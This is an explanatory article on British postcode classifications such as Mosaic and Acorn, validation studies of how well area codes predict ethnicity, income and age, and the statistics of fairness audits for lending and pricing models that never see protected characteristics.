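# Postcode classifications, inferred ethnicity, income and age, and fairness audits of AI systems that never see protected characteristics

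## What postcode classifications are and what a fairness audit measures

A geodemographic classification sorts small areas or households into types by the characteristics of the people who live there. Two well-known commercial ones in Britain are Mosaic, from the credit reference agency Experian, and Acorn, from the data company CACI. Anyone with a postcode can look up its type and read a description of the likely residents, such as students in halls, retired owners of bungalows or well-paid professionals in city flats. Retailers use the types to choose sites and target mailings, councils use them to plan services, and Durham Police for a time used Mosaic in a tool for custody decisions.

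Postcode classifications carry information about age, income and sometimes ethnicity, even when the customer has disclosed none of these. A company can keep ethnicity out of its records and its lending or pricing model, and still give the model a code that is common in one ethnic group and rare in another. A fairness audit tests whether a system's decisions, prices or errors differ between groups, and whether any difference has a legitimate explanation. This is difficult when the company has no record of who belongs to each group, mostly because the auditor needs that information to calculate the differences.

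### From postcode to type

British postcodes are small. CACI's *Acorn Technical Guide* (2023) puts the median residential postcode at 13 households and 31 residents, and only 1% have more than 64 households. The mean is somewhat higher, at about 17 addresses, because the Royal Mail's file has 31 million addresses in 1.8 million postcodes. The smallest units in the published census tables, called output areas, usually contain a hundred households or more, so anyone classifying postcodes has to estimate what the census does not report at that scale. In CACI's example, a few streets of retirement housing share an output area with detached houses owned by wealthy couples. The census figures combine the two groups, and CACI separates them using its own list of more than 8,000 housing developments for older people.

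The builder of a postcode classification chooses variables, puts them on a common scale, groups similar areas or households, and then names and describes the groups. CACI lists about forty main variables for Acorn, including house prices, qualifications, occupation, housing tenure, household composition, benefit claims, six age bands and two estimates of household income.

The common scale matters because a house price in pounds would otherwise swamp a percentage of pensioners. The usual method is to subtract the national average from each value and divide by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely the values spread:

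z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Suppose 14% of people in the average postcode are over 70, with a standard deviation of 10 percentage points. A postcode where 34% are over 70 then scores +2 on that variable. A house price two standard deviations above the average also scores +2, so the two count equally.

After this step each postcode is a point in a space with one dimension per variable, and nearby points have similar residents. A standard clustering method, k-means, starts with a chosen number of centres, assigns each point to its nearest centre, moves each centre to the average position of its points, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the total squared distance between points and their centres. Experian's *Citizen Insight, Segmentation (Mosaic) & Visualisation* (2025), which offers custom segments to public bodies, describes the same aim of making households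 as similar as possible within a segment and as different as possible from those in other segments. The number of types is a commercial choice.

CACI moved away from the textbook method in 2023. With dozens of variables, the distances between points become more alike and clusters blur, so CACI now uses a deep learning algorithm to compress the data into fewer dimensions before clustering it. It also defines the types and assigns postcodes to them in separate steps, which lets it use data covering only part of the country. It assigns estates built since the census to types by regression on recent figures such as house prices and population density.

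CACI tests the finished Acorn classification on market research surveys. It uses a random half of the respondents to rank the Acorn types by how common a characteristic is among their residents, then measures on the other half how well the ranking separates people who have the characteristic from people who do not. CACI therefore judges the classification by how well it predicts residents' characteristics from their postcodes.

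### What goes into Mosaic

The Mosaic editions of the 2010s had 15 groups, divided into 66 types with names such as Village Retirement, Student Scene and High Rise Residents. According to Experian's 2016 brochure *Mosaic Public Sector*, the company condensed more than 850 million pieces of information into these types. It used over 450 variables "for clustering and interpretation", so a type's description can include facts that played no part in forming it. Leeds Observatory's *Introduction to Experian Mosaic customer segmentation*, a guide for users of Leeds City Council's data, describes members of the group Senior Security as almost all retired, with an average age of 75. In the group Domestic Success, couples in their late 30s and 40s with well-paid managerial and professional jobs typically head the households.

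Much of the public detail about the underlying data comes from litigation between Experian and the data protection regulator. In *Experian Limited v The Information Commissioner* (2023), the First-tier Tribunal found that Experian's marketing arm processed data on around 51 million people, effectively the whole adult population. A profile could hold up to 13 actual attributes, 49 derived data points and 370 modelled (predicted) ones. Experian drew on the open electoral register, Companies House, the register of county court judgments, outside suppliers, and names, addresses and dates of birth from its credit reference business. It fed some of the profiles into Mosaic along with non-personal data, then attached the resulting codes to the profiles. The regulator had objected that people could not be expected to know about this processing. The tribunal ordered Experian to notify people whose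 data came from the public registers but required little else of it. The Upper Tribunal dismissed the regulator's appeal in *Information Commissioner v Experian Limited* (2024).

Using a code doesn't require any of that material. A shop with a list of delivery postcodes can attach a type to each one without knowing anything else about the customer. Under the tribunal's definitions, a Mosaic segment for a postcode or household does not identify anyone, but it becomes personal data once Experian attaches it to a named individual's profile.

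Experian (2025) launched the current edition, Mosaic 8, on 2 July 2025. It has 18 groups and 68 types, among them High-Flying Metropolitans, Country Heritage and Respectable Retirement. According to Experian's *What is Mosaic?*, 74% of the inputs are at household level. In the launch announcement, Experian promises to distinguish "neighbours in the same postcode" and presents the edition as an escape from "outdated census-based approaches". The claim about the census is at least partly marketing, because Experian's public explanation of how it builds Mosaic still lists the 2021 Census as a source, alongside Land Registry records and modelled data from its marketing database.

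When a classification codes individual households, a user with a full address can get the household's own type, while a user with only a postcode gets one label for what is usually a mixture. The Guild of One-Name Studies, a society for surname research, reports figures for an earlier edition from Richard Webber, the originator of geodemographic classification. The average postcode contained 3.1 different household types, only 22% of postcodes consisted of a single type, and one postcode had 18. Treating a postcode's label as a fact about a particular resident is the ecological fallacy, the error of assuming that what is true of an area on average is true of each person in it.

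### Ethnicity as an input and as a description

Acorn uses census data on ethnicity. CACI lists the South Asian, Chinese, Black African and Black Caribbean populations among Acorn's main variables. Experian also names ethnicity as one of the dimensions of the American edition of Mosaic.

Experian's *Download a copy of our latest Article 14 Notice* states that the company's marketing business does not "obtain or use any special categories of personal data, such as ethnicity". Special category data is the data protection term for certain sensitive facts about an identifiable person, including ethnicity, religion and health. The statement therefore rules out a record of an individual's ethnicity as an input, but not the ethnic make-up of a census area, which is a statistic about a place. Experian's public explanation of Mosaic mentions the census without listing the tables it uses, so area-level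 ethnicity may or may not be an input to Mosaic 8, the British edition.

Personal names are a second possible route. Webber, who had earlier worked on both Mosaic and Acorn, examined how companies and governments can infer people's origins from their names in *Using names to segment customers by cultural, ethnic or religious origin* (2006). The privacy campaign group Big Brother Watch (2019) obtained an Experian presentation that it said included "family/personal names linked to ethnicity" among the data behind Mosaic. This is weak evidence about current practice, because the group was campaigning against the product and the presentation concerned an older edition, but it suggests that ethnicity had some role in the classification. Experian also used names to illustrate its types, associating Stacey with Families with Needs, and Abdi and Asha with Crowded Kaleidoscope. The current notice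 mentions names as contact details and as a means of matching records.

Mosaic's descriptions used to mention ethnicity explicitly. The 2016 brochure included a type called Asian Heritage, "large extended families in neighbourhoods with a strong South Asian tradition". Big Brother Watch found that by 2019 Experian had renamed it Large Family Living. The later description is of large families in traditional terraces, in neighbourhoods "with a strong community identity". The descriptions in the Mosaic 8 launch announcement mention age, income, family and housing, but not ethnicity. Close Kin, for instance, consists of city families with mid-range incomes and full houses of adult and school-age children.

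Experian denies using individual ethnicity as an input and has dropped its most explicit ethnic label from the output. Renaming a cluster does not change which households are in it, because naming is the last step in building the classification. If Large Family Living contains the same households as Asian Heritage did, the code carries the same information about ethnicity as before, but users can no longer tell this from the label.

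### What the law protects

Discrimination law forbids unjustified disadvantage linked to certain attributes, called protected characteristics. In Great Britain, the Equality Act 2010 lists nine: age, disability, gender reassignment, marriage and civil partnership, pregnancy and maternity, race (including colour, nationality and ethnic or national origins), religion or belief, sex, and sexual orientation. Income and address are not on the list. The wider term "sensitive attribute" covers the protected characteristics as well as attributes such as income that people may reasonably care about but equality law does not protect.

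In *Discrimination, artificial intelligence, and algorithmic decision-making*, a study for the Council of Europe, Zuiderveen Borgesius (2018) warned that an AI system can invent new classes of people that do not correlate with any protected characteristic. Most discrimination statutes would not apply to such classes, even if the treatment reinforced social inequality. The same would be true of a postcode classification that tracked only income, though real classifications rarely track only one thing.

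A proxy is a variable, or a combination of variables, that carries information about an unrecorded attribute. An attribute-blind model does not receive the protected characteristic as an input. The term describes only the model's inputs, not its results. A model that receives a Mosaic type but no ethnicity field is therefore blind to ethnicity, even if the type is a strong proxy for it.

British law distinguishes two kinds of discrimination. Direct discrimination means treating someone less favourably because of a protected characteristic, as when a bank refuses a loan because the applicant is Black. Apart from specific statutory exceptions, an organisation can justify direct discrimination only where the characteristic is age. Indirect discrimination means applying a rule to everyone that puts people who share a protected characteristic at a particular disadvantage. The rule is unlawful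 unless the organisation can show it is a proportionate means of achieving a legitimate aim. American lawyers draw a similar line between disparate treatment and disparate impact. Zuiderveen Borgesius gives the example of an employer that trains a system to find good staff, defined as people who are rarely late. If people with an immigrant background are poorer on average and live further from work, this definition counts against them, even when they outperform colleagues in other respects.

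Using a proxy can sometimes amount to direct discrimination. In *James v Eastleigh Borough Council* (1990), the House of Lords held that a council had directly discriminated by sex when it gave free swimming to people of state pension age, because that age was then 60 for women and 65 for men. No postcode type divides ethnic groups so exactly. A complaint about a lender's use of postcode types would therefore normally be one of indirect discrimination, unless the lender had chosen the types because of who lived there. Such a complaint depends on measuring how much worse one group fares and whether risk or cost accounts for the difference.

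### The numbers an audit compares

A disparity is a difference between groups in a model's decisions, prices or error rates. In an invented example, a lender has 2,000 applicants, half from each of two ethnic groups, and we assume for now that an auditor knows which applicants would repay.

| | Group A | Group B | All applicants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Applicants | 1,000 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| Would repay | 800 | 700 | 1,500 |
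| Approved | 700 (70%) | 500 (50%) | 1,200 (60%) |
| Average interest rate on approved loans | 8.0% | 9.5% | 8.6% |
| Would repay, but refused | 160 of 800 (20%) | 245 of 700 (35%) | 405 of 1,500 (27%) |
| Would not repay, but approved | 60 of 200 (30%) | 45 of 300 (15%) | 105 of 500 (21%) |

The decision rate is the simplest measure. Group B's approval rate is 20 percentage points lower than group A's, a ratio of 0.71. In employment cases, American regulators treat a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. On price, borrowers in group B pay 1.5 points more. Neither figure is enough to tell whether the lender acts unfairly, because the groups also differ in repayment. A lender that could predict repayment perfectly would approve 80% of group A and 70% of group B, so a ten-point gap could arise without any mistakes.

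Comparing error rates accounts for that difference, because it compares people whose outcomes are the same. Among applicants who would repay, the lender turns away 35% of group B and 20% of group A. Among those who would default, it approves 15% of group B and 30% of group A. Both kinds of mistake favour group A, which is much harder to explain by risk than the gap in approvals. But error rates also need the most data. A real lender never finds out whether the people it refused would have repaid, so an auditor usually has to estimate the fifth row of the table. A fair price comparison should compare borrowers with similar loans and similar risk.

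Each of these measures is a fraction or an average within a group. To compute group B's approval rate, the auditor divides the number of approved members by the total number of members, and both counts require knowing who belongs to group B. A lender with no record of ethnicity can fill in only the right-hand column of the table. Its overall approval rate of 60% is consistent with the table, but equally consistent with approving 60% of each group, or everyone in group A and only 20% of group B. Data on more customers would make the 60% more precise but would not show which of these is true. The auditor therefore has to obtain or estimate each person's group, and a company nearly always has a name and an address to work from.

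## Validation studies of how well area codes predict ethnicity, income and age

Researchers test how much an address reveals about a person by comparing people's self-reported income, ethnicity or age with the area codes for where they live. Much of this work comes from medicine and university admissions, where people wanted to know how well off someone was but often had only a postcode.

### Income

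Danesh, Gault and colleagues (1999), in *Postcodes as useful markers of social class*, tested a commercial program called FIND, which estimated household income from the postcode alone. It used the annual incomes and full addresses that members of 11 million British households, about half the total, gave a marketing company between 1985 and 1993. FIND's producers adjusted the incomes for region and inflation, then took a weighted average for each postcode with at least six responding households. For postcodes with fewer, they added responses from neighbouring postcodes until they considered the figure reliable.

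The researchers compared these estimates with the Family Resources Survey, a government survey whose interviewers ask households about all their sources of income. Of the eligible households, 70% (26,445) answered its socioeconomic questions in 1995–96. Across 26,282 respondents, the correlation between the postcode estimate and reported weekly household income was 0.40.

Leaving aside its sign, a correlation (r) runs from 0 for no linear relationship to 1 for a perfect one. Its square is the share of the variation in one quantity that the other accounts for:

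share of variance explained = r² = 0.40² = 0.16

The postcode estimate therefore accounted for about 16% of the variation in household income. Using it to guess a particular household's income makes the typical error only about 8% smaller than guessing the average every time, because the error is multiplied by √(1 − r²), which is 0.92 here.

Danesh and colleagues still judged the estimates useful, which is reasonable given their purpose. When they ranked the households by postcode estimate and split them into three equal groups, the groups differed substantially in reported income, years of education, home ownership, social class and possession of consumer goods. Even if the estimates are wrong for particular people, an epidemiologist with thousands of patients can use such differences to check whether a link between a risk factor and a disease persists after allowing for class, or whether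 people who refuse to join a study are poorer than those who agree.

In a commentary published with the study, Ben-Shlomo and Davey Smith objected that the study didn't show whether the new measure was better than existing census scores. They also doubted that smaller areas were automatically better, citing American research in which areas of 5,000 people predicted self-reported health little better than areas of 25,000. An average of a handful of households is subject to sampling error, and people who answer a marketing survey may not resemble their neighbours.

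They worried more about how researchers would use the figures. Death rates differ more between rich and poor people than between rich and poor areas, because every area contains a mix of both. A researcher who knew only how rich or poor each area was would underestimate the effect of a person's own economic position, and might attribute part of that effect to something recorded for each individual, such as smoking.

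In *Postcodes don't indicate individuals' social class*, McLoone and Ellaway (1999) tested a company's income estimates and a census measure against the reported household incomes of 2,175 people in 1,579 enumeration districts, the small census areas of the time. The company's estimates for those districts had a correlation of 0.48 with reported income. The Carstairs score, a deprivation index calculated from the census, did almost as well, at 0.44. McLoone and Ellaway also plotted household incomes in the Scottish districts with the highest and lowest estimated averages, with each group covering 1% of households. Incomes varied widely within each group, and the two groups overlapped substantially. They concluded that it would be unsafe to assume an individual's class from an address.

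The two sides had found correlations of similar size. They disagreed mainly about whether a measure that separates large groups should be called a marker of social class. McLoone and Ellaway were right about individuals, which is the relevant case when a company makes decisions about one customer at a time.

Jerrim (2021), in *Measuring Disadvantage*, used better income data, from the parents of 7,439 children in England who had reported their family income six times between the child's infancy and age 14. One unusual year can't distort this measure of long-run income much. Jerrim compared it with several measures that universities use to identify disadvantaged applicants, including Acorn, and counted the poorest fifth of children as low-income.

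| Measure | Size of area | Correlation with long-run family income | Low-income children missed | Other children wrongly counted as low-income |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Acorn | Postcode, about 15 households | 0.54 | 24% | 31% |
| Index of Multiple Deprivation | About 650 households | 0.48 | 27% | 30% |
| Output Area Classification | About 125 households | 0.41 | 27% | 32% |
| POLAR | About 7,500 people | 0.38 | 39% | 48% |
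| Family income in a single year | The family itself | 0.81 | 14% | 21% |

The Index of Multiple Deprivation, the official ranking of English neighbourhoods, combines income with employment, health, education, crime, housing and the local environment. The Output Area Classification is a free geodemographic classification from the Office for National Statistics. POLAR records how many young people in an area go to university. For all of these except the Output Area Classification, Jerrim set the dividing line between disadvantaged and other children where it produced the fewest errors.

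Acorn was the best of the area measures and accounted for about 29% of the variation in income. Out of every 1,000 children, Jerrim's best cutoff classified about 410 as disadvantaged, including 152 of the 200 in the poorest fifth. So about 63% of those classified as disadvantaged were not from the poorest fifth, though some were presumably only a little better off. CACI has since rebuilt Acorn, so these figures describe the older version.

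*Exploring the validity of using the English index of multiple deprivation* (2026) linked the 2019 edition of the index to incomes from Understanding Society, a large household survey. The index accounted for about 5% of the variation in household income and 1% of the variation in individual income, much less than the 23% implied by Jerrim's correlation of 0.48.

Part of this gap probably comes from how each study measured income. A single year's income correlates at only 0.81 with long-run income. If the index is related to one year's income only through long-run income, Jerrim's correlation of 0.48 would fall to 0.39 (0.48 × 0.81) for a single year, or 15% of the variation. The rest of the gap may come from differences in who took part. Jerrim's families all had a child of about the same age, while a general survey also includes students, pensioners and people living alone, whose incomes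 differ for reasons unrelated to the neighbourhood. The 2026 study found the index especially poor for people under 25 and for single people without children, which fits this explanation. Individual income is even harder to predict, because a high earner and a partner with no earnings can share an address.

Jerrim found that children from ethnic minorities, children in London, and the children of renters, single parents and young mothers were more likely to be poor than other children with the same score on the Index of Multiple Deprivation. If an auditor uses the index to adjust for income when comparing a lender's treatment of two ethnic groups, the adjustment removes only part of the income difference between them, and the remainder looks like an effect of ethnicity.

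Jerrim would prefer universities to use an individual measure, the number of years a child has been eligible for free school meals. *Who counts as socioeconomically disadvantaged for the purposes of widening access* (2022) comes to a similar view, on the grounds that area measures direct too much of a limited budget to people who are not disadvantaged.

### The ecological fallacy in an invented town

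Correlations suit income, which is a matter of degree, but group membership is easier to describe by counting people. Suppose that 10% of a town's 100,000 residents belong to a group, and that one area code covers 5,000 residents, 60% of them members.

| | Members | Non-members | All residents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inside the code | 3,000 | 2,000 | 5,000 |
| Elsewhere in the town | 7,000 | 88,000 | 95,000 |
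| Whole town | 10,000 | 90,000 | 100,000 |

The group makes up 60% of the code's residents, six times its share of the town. That difference is very useful for marketing, but someone who assumes that everyone in the code is a member will be wrong about 2,000 of the 5,000 residents, or 40%. This is the ecological fallacy, which treats a figure for an area as if it described each resident. The same assumption would also identify only 3,000 of the town's 10,000 members, or 30%, because most members live outside the code.

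Overall accuracy hides both problems. Guessing "member" inside the code and "non-member" everywhere else is right for 91,000 people, or 91% of the town, but guessing that nobody in the town is a member is right for 90%. Any accuracy figure for a small group therefore needs comparing with the accuracy achievable without using addresses.

Decisions based on the code can still do harm. If an insurer adds a surcharge for everyone in the code, 30% of the group pays it, compared with 2.2% of everyone else, so a member is about 13 times as likely to pay. This is true even if the insurer doesn't know, and can't correctly guess, who is a member.

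### Ethnicity

Harris and Feng (2016), in *Putting the geography into geodemographics*, took a 2% random sample of state school pupils in Greater London in 2011. Of the 8,420 pupils, 1,329 (15.8%) were Asian, which in this study meant of Bangladeshi, Indian or Pakistani heritage. The researchers matched each pupil's home to its neighbourhood type in the London Output Area Classification, a free scheme that sorts the capital's small census areas into eight broad types and 19 narrower ones.

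In the broad type called Settled Asians, 35.6% of pupils were Asian, the highest share of any broad type. The label was still wrong for nearly two in three pupils. The narrower types separated pupils better. The Asian share was 66.7% in East End Asians, 60.7% in Bangladeshi Enclaves and, at the low end, 2.7% in City Enclaves. In Elderly Asians it was 18.4%, barely above the sample average.

East End Asians and Bangladeshi Enclaves were the only two types with an Asian majority, so the most accurate guess from type alone is that all pupils in those areas are Asian and no pupils elsewhere are. The two types contained 714 pupils, of whom 452 were Asian, so the guess is wrong for 37% of the pupils in those areas and correctly identifies 34% of all the Asian pupils. The corresponding figures in the invented town were 40% and 30%. Across the whole sample, the guess is right 86.5% of the time, compared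 with 84.2% for assuming that no pupil is Asian.

Harris and Feng chose this as an easy test. The London classification uses census figures on ethnicity as an input, so it should predict ethnicity well. A scheme built without those figures might do worse, although housing, income and household size would still carry some of the same information.

They also found that the ethnic makeup of a neighbourhood type can differ between boroughs. In Tower Hamlets, 201 of the 268 sampled pupils (75%) in Bangladeshi Enclaves were Asian, compared with 43 of 134 (32%) in the rest of London. When Harris and Feng added the borough and other local geography to their model, the correlation between its predictions and the true Asian share of each small area rose from 0.66 to 0.74. A company that holds both a neighbourhood type and a full postcode can improve its predictions in the same way.

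Labels can also identify the wrong minority. *Developing an Individual-level Geodemographic Classification* (Burns, See and colleagues, 2017) compared the 2001 Output Area Classification with census figures for Leeds. Afro-Caribbean residents outnumbered Asian residents in 30 of the 217 areas labelled Asian Communities, and the reverse was true in 22 of the 55 areas labelled Afro-Caribbean Communities. The classification was better at identifying areas with many minority residents than at identifying which minority they belonged to. One reason is that it summarises many characteristics, so areas with similar housing, jobs and families can get the same label even if their residents have different origins.

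More recent censuses suggest that location has become a weaker guide to ethnicity. *Ethnic diversification and neighbourhood mixing*, by Catney, Lloyd and colleagues, uses small-area figures from the four censuses between 1991 and 2021. The Royal Geographical Society's summary of this research, *England and Wales are more ethnically diverse and less segregated than ever*, reports that residential segregation fell steadily over the period for all ethnic groups. The roughly 36,000 neighbourhoods in the analysis are much larger than postcodes, so some streets may remain more segregated than the figures imply.

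A segregation index also doesn't translate directly into the chance of guessing one person's ethnicity correctly, and the accuracy figures above come from 2011 or earlier. Wright, Catney and colleagues, in *Neighbourhood Ethnic Diversification in Urban and Rural England and Wales*, put the minority ethnic share of the population at over 18% in the 2021 census. Assuming that every resident belonged to the white majority, without looking at an address, would therefore have given a baseline accuracy of about 82%.

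### Age

Some kinds of housing admit only one age group. Most students in halls of residence are in their late teens or early twenties, and retirement developments usually set a minimum age. Acorn's builders use lists of student accommodation, care homes and housing for older people to identify such places directly. Nearly everyone in Mosaic's Senior Security group is retired, so knowing that a person's postcode is in that group is informative about their age.

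People of many ages live on an ordinary street. A couple aged 42 may live with children aged 10 and 13, next door to an 80-year-old widow who bought her house at 35. Even a type with a clear life stage, such as Mosaic's Domestic Success, describes the adults who head the household, and a random resident could just as easily be one of their children. A postcode is therefore a better guide to the age of a bank's or energy supplier's named customer, who is nearly always an adult, than to the age of a random resident.

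A postcode can differ clearly from the average and still be a poor predictor of any one resident's age. In the invented example used earlier to explain scaling, 34% of a postcode's residents were over 70, well above the average. A user who assumes that a given resident is over 70 will be wrong about two times in three.

The names of area types exaggerate how similar their residents are. In Harris and Feng's sample, 291 of the 8,420 London schoolchildren lived in areas classified as Detached Retirement. Burns and colleagues cite an older classification in which a type called Young Married Suburbia included many people aged 45 and over.

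Other codes indirectly give a little information about age. *Using Census data to derive a new area-based measure of deprivation*, by HESA, the agency that collects British university statistics, reports that the most deprived census areas tend to have younger residents. Earnings in Britain peak when people are in their forties, so a code that tracks income will also tend to track age. However, a poor pensioner and a poor student could easily share a code.

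The income and ethnicity studies did not test guesses about age, and the comparisons of labels with residents don't give an error rate for such guesses. CACI's own test of Acorn measures how well the types rank people on a characteristic, not how often a guess about one person is right. The case for treating retirement and student areas as informative about age therefore rests on who can live there. That case is strong, but it doesn't give an accuracy figure for postcodes in general.

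### Area size, segregation and the date of the data

Small changes to the invented town can greatly change how useful the code is. In the table below, "larger area" means the code covers the same 5,000 people plus 20,000 others typical of the rest of the town. "Less segregation" keeps the code at 5,000 people but halves the number of group members in it. In "the group doubles elsewhere", the town still has 100,000 people, but the group grows from 10,000 to 20,000, with all the growth outside the code.

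| | Members inside the code | Members as a share of its residents | Over-representation | Share of the group living there |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original town | 3,000 of 5,000 | 60% | 6 times | 30% |
| Larger area | 4,474 of 25,000 | 18% | 1.8 times | 45% |
| Less segregation | 1,500 of 5,000 | 30% | 3 times | 15% |
| The group doubles elsewhere | 3,000 of 5,000 | 60% | 3 times | 15% |

When the area is larger or segregation is lower, members are no longer a majority inside the code. The best guess for every resident is then "non-member", so knowing the code does not make guesses more accurate, even though the group is still over-represented there.

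McLoone and Ellaway's study gives the clearest real evidence on the effect of area size, because they kept the people and the income data the same and changed only the areas. When they replaced enumeration districts with postcode sectors, which are much larger, the correlation fell from 0.48 to 0.38 and the share of variation explained fell from 23% to 14%.

*Comparisons of individual- and area-level socioeconomic status as proxies for individual-level measures* found the same pattern in American data on about 3.5 million people. The correlation between having a high household income and living in an area with above-average income was 0.232 for census tracts and 0.157 for counties. These figures are lower than most of the British ones partly because the study classed incomes only as high or low, which discards a lot of detail.

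McCartney, Hoggett and colleagues (2023), in *How well do area-based deprivation indices identify income- and employment-deprived individuals*, found that the most deprived fifth of areas contained 45% of people on income-related benefits in Scotland, 43% in England and 38% in Wales. More than half therefore lived outside the areas that a policy for deprived neighbourhoods would normally target. Earlier research in Scotland, using postcode sectors and the 2001 Carstairs score, found 34% of income-deprived households in the most deprived fifth. McCartney and colleagues attribute the improvement to smaller areas, which is probably part of the explanation, but the index and the date also changed.

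The *English indices of deprivation 2025* (2025) rank 33,755 areas with an average of 1,500 people each, compared with about 40 in the average postcode, according to Burns and colleagues. But a smaller area doesn't guarantee a better prediction. In Jerrim's comparison, the Output Area Classification had a lower correlation with income than the Index of Multiple Deprivation, although its areas are about a fifth of the size. The index ranks areas by deprivation, with income as one of its main components, while the classification sorts them into types that aren't ordered from poor to rich.

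Studies abroad have drawn different conclusions from similar evidence. *Assessment of the ecological bias of seven aggregate social deprivation indices*, a French study of 10,000 people, found that its indices would rank a randomly chosen deprived person as more deprived than a randomly chosen person who was not about 70% of the time, compared with 50% by chance. It described the indices as quite good proxies. In Slovenia, *Estimation of the Ecological Fallacy in the Geographical Analysis* tested areas ranging from polling districts to whole regions and found none that separated deprived from affluent individuals well. A 70% success rate may be acceptable for planning clinics, but it is poor for a decision about one person.

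The date of the data matters most for ethnicity, because the population has changed quickly. Wright and colleagues report that the minority ethnic share in England and Wales was 8.7% in 2001, less than half the 2021 figure, and that diversity grew in every type of neighbourhood. A company using a 2001 profile would miss much of the minority population in areas that used to be almost entirely white. In the last row of the table, the old figure of 60% is still correct for the code, but the code now contains only 15% of the group, so anyone relying on the old profile would overestimate how much of the group they could reach through it.

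Between censuses, researchers can use GeoDS's dataset *Modelled Ethnicity Proportions (LSOA Geography)*, which estimates each neighbourhood's ethnic make-up every year from residents' names, though its figures may differ from census counts. Income data also go out of date. Danesh and colleagues tested FIND against a survey conducted up to ten years after people had reported the incomes it relied on, and adjusting for inflation could not correct for households that had moved. The age profile of student halls changes little, though, because each year's new residents are about the same age as those they replace.

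### What Mosaic adds to deprivation and ethnicity

None of the ethnicity tests above used Mosaic. A study of cancer patients used it, but to test whether the Mosaic group still predicts something about people after researchers account for their other characteristics.

Bright, Gildea and colleagues (2020), in *Does geodemographic segmentation explain differences in route of cancer diagnosis*, studied 36,194 lung cancer patients and 32,984 colorectal (bowel) cancer patients diagnosed in England in 2016. Some were diagnosed only after an emergency, which tends to mean worse short-term survival and may reflect a delay in seeking help. The researchers predicted emergency diagnosis from age, sex, deprivation and ethnicity, then added the patient's Mosaic group to see what changed.

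The results are odds ratios. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. An odds ratio divides the odds in one group by the odds in another, so a ratio of 1 means the odds are the same in both groups.

| Comparison | Colorectal cancer | Lung cancer |
|---|---|---|
| Most against least deprived, without Mosaic in the model | 1.67 | 1.42 |
| Most against least deprived, with Mosaic in the model | 1.28 | 1.18 |
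| Highest-risk against lowest-risk Mosaic group, no adjustment | 2.30 | 1.59 |
| Highest-risk against lowest-risk Mosaic group, after adjustment | 1.89 | 1.66 |

Adding Mosaic to the model cut the association with deprivation, measured on a logarithmic scale, by about half for both cancers. Mosaic and deprivation therefore overlap considerably, as the income studies suggest they would. But the differences between Mosaic groups persisted after the adjustment, shrinking by about a quarter for colorectal cancer and growing slightly for lung cancer. Two patients of the same age, sex, ethnicity and level of deprivation could still have noticeably different chances of an emergency diagnosis if they belonged to different Mosaic groups.

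The comparison makes Mosaic look somewhat better than it is, because picking the highest and lowest of many groups after seeing the results will produce a large ratio partly by chance. British health researchers also usually measure deprivation by area, as McCartney and colleagues point out. If deprivation was measured that way here, some of what Mosaic appears to add could be a finer measurement of the same deprivation. Household type, car ownership or distance from a surgery might account for some of the rest, and the results can't separate these explanations.

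The cancer results give auditors a reason not to treat a Mosaic code as a proxy for ethnicity and income alone. If a lender's refusals still vary by Mosaic group after the auditor adjusts for both, the remaining difference could reflect a legitimate predictor of repayment, another protected characteristic such as age or disability, or differences in income that an area-based adjustment misses.

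## The theory of how a model can act on an attribute it was never given

A lender's model can receive a postcode type that helps predict ethnicity and still make decisions that don't depend on ethnicity. Three claims about such a model are easy to confuse. The weakest is that somebody could predict the attribute from the model's inputs. A stronger claim is that the model encodes the attribute, so that somebody could read it from the model's internal state (the numbers it calculates between input and output). The strongest is that the model uses the attribute, meaning that its output depends on that information.

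*Proxy Discrimination in Data-Driven Systems* (Datta, Fredrikson and colleagues, 2017) illustrates the difference with a bank that knows applicants' ZIP codes. In a simplified version there are four codes, two all white and two all Black, so the code reveals race exactly. If the bank lends only in the two white areas, it discriminates as effectively as if it had asked applicants their race. If it lends in one white area and one Black area, perhaps because both are suburban, the inputs still reveal race but the decisions are unrelated to it. A neural network making those suburban loans might still encode race if its early layers kept all four codes separate and only its last layer grouped the suburbs together.

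An auditor who successfully trains a second model to predict race from the bank's inputs has therefore established only the weakest claim. *Fairness Testing for Algorithmic Pricing* (2026) makes the same point about insurance. Accurate prediction of the attribute means that proxy discrimination could happen, but it doesn't measure how much occurs in a particular pricing model.

### Redundant encoding

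*Fairness Through Awareness* (Dwork, Hardt and colleagues, 2011) lists several forms of discrimination that a fair classifier should rule out. One is discrimination based on redundant encoding, in which a decision-maker replaces an explicit test for membership of a protected group with one that is essentially equivalent in practice. The attribute is redundant because other data already contain it, so deleting the field that records it achieves little. The paper's example is Facebook, where deleting a man's stated sex and sexual preference would not hide that he was gay, because his friendships could reveal it. Such an encoding can have a discriminatory effect even if nobody knows it exists.

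"Fairness Through Awareness" describes redlining, the practice of denying financial services to neighbourhoods because the residents are poor or people of colour, as a well-known case of redundant encoding. It also discusses a commercial classification much like Mosaic, in which the advertising network [x+1] used people's browsing, location and shopping to put them into one of 66 groups. One group, White Picket Fences, had a median household income of just over $50,000 and was made up of people aged 25 to 44 with children and some college education. Capital One used the groups to decide which credit card to show a visitor, which raised the concern that lenders could steer minorities towards worse offers.

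Dwork and colleagues proposed that a classifier should treat people similarly if they are similar for the purpose of the task. A body such as a regulator or a civil rights organisation would have to define that similarity, which Dwork and colleagues acknowledged was one of the most challenging parts of the proposal.

British postcode types don't usually meet the "essentially equivalent" standard, because even the most distinctive London types include many people from outside the group and miss most of its members. Lenders also have ordinary reasons to want the data. Zuiderveen Borgesius quotes the legal scholars Barocas and Selbst, who point out that criteria relevant to a decision can also be reliable proxies, so removing them makes the decisions less accurate. The harder problem is therefore a variable that reflects partly the protected attribute and partly something else.

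### What happens when a regression leaves the attribute out

Suppose an insurer's expected cost for a customer is

y = c + βx + γa

where c is a base cost, x is 1 for customers who live in a certain area and 0 for everyone else, and a is 1 for members of an ethnic group and 0 for non-members. Living in the area adds β to the cost, and membership adds γ. The insurer leaves a out of its model, but membership is related to where people live:

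a = d + δx + v

Here δ is the slope of a on x. With a yes-or-no area, it equals the group's share of residents inside the area minus its share elsewhere. The last term, v, is the part of membership that the area doesn't predict. Substituting the second equation into the first gives

y = (c + γd) + (β + γδ)x + γv

Because v is uncorrelated with x, a regression of cost on area treats γv as noise and estimates the coefficient on x as β + γδ instead of β. Statisticians call the extra term, γδ, omitted-variable bias. It disappears only if membership makes no difference to cost (γ = 0) or the group is equally common inside and outside the area (δ = 0).

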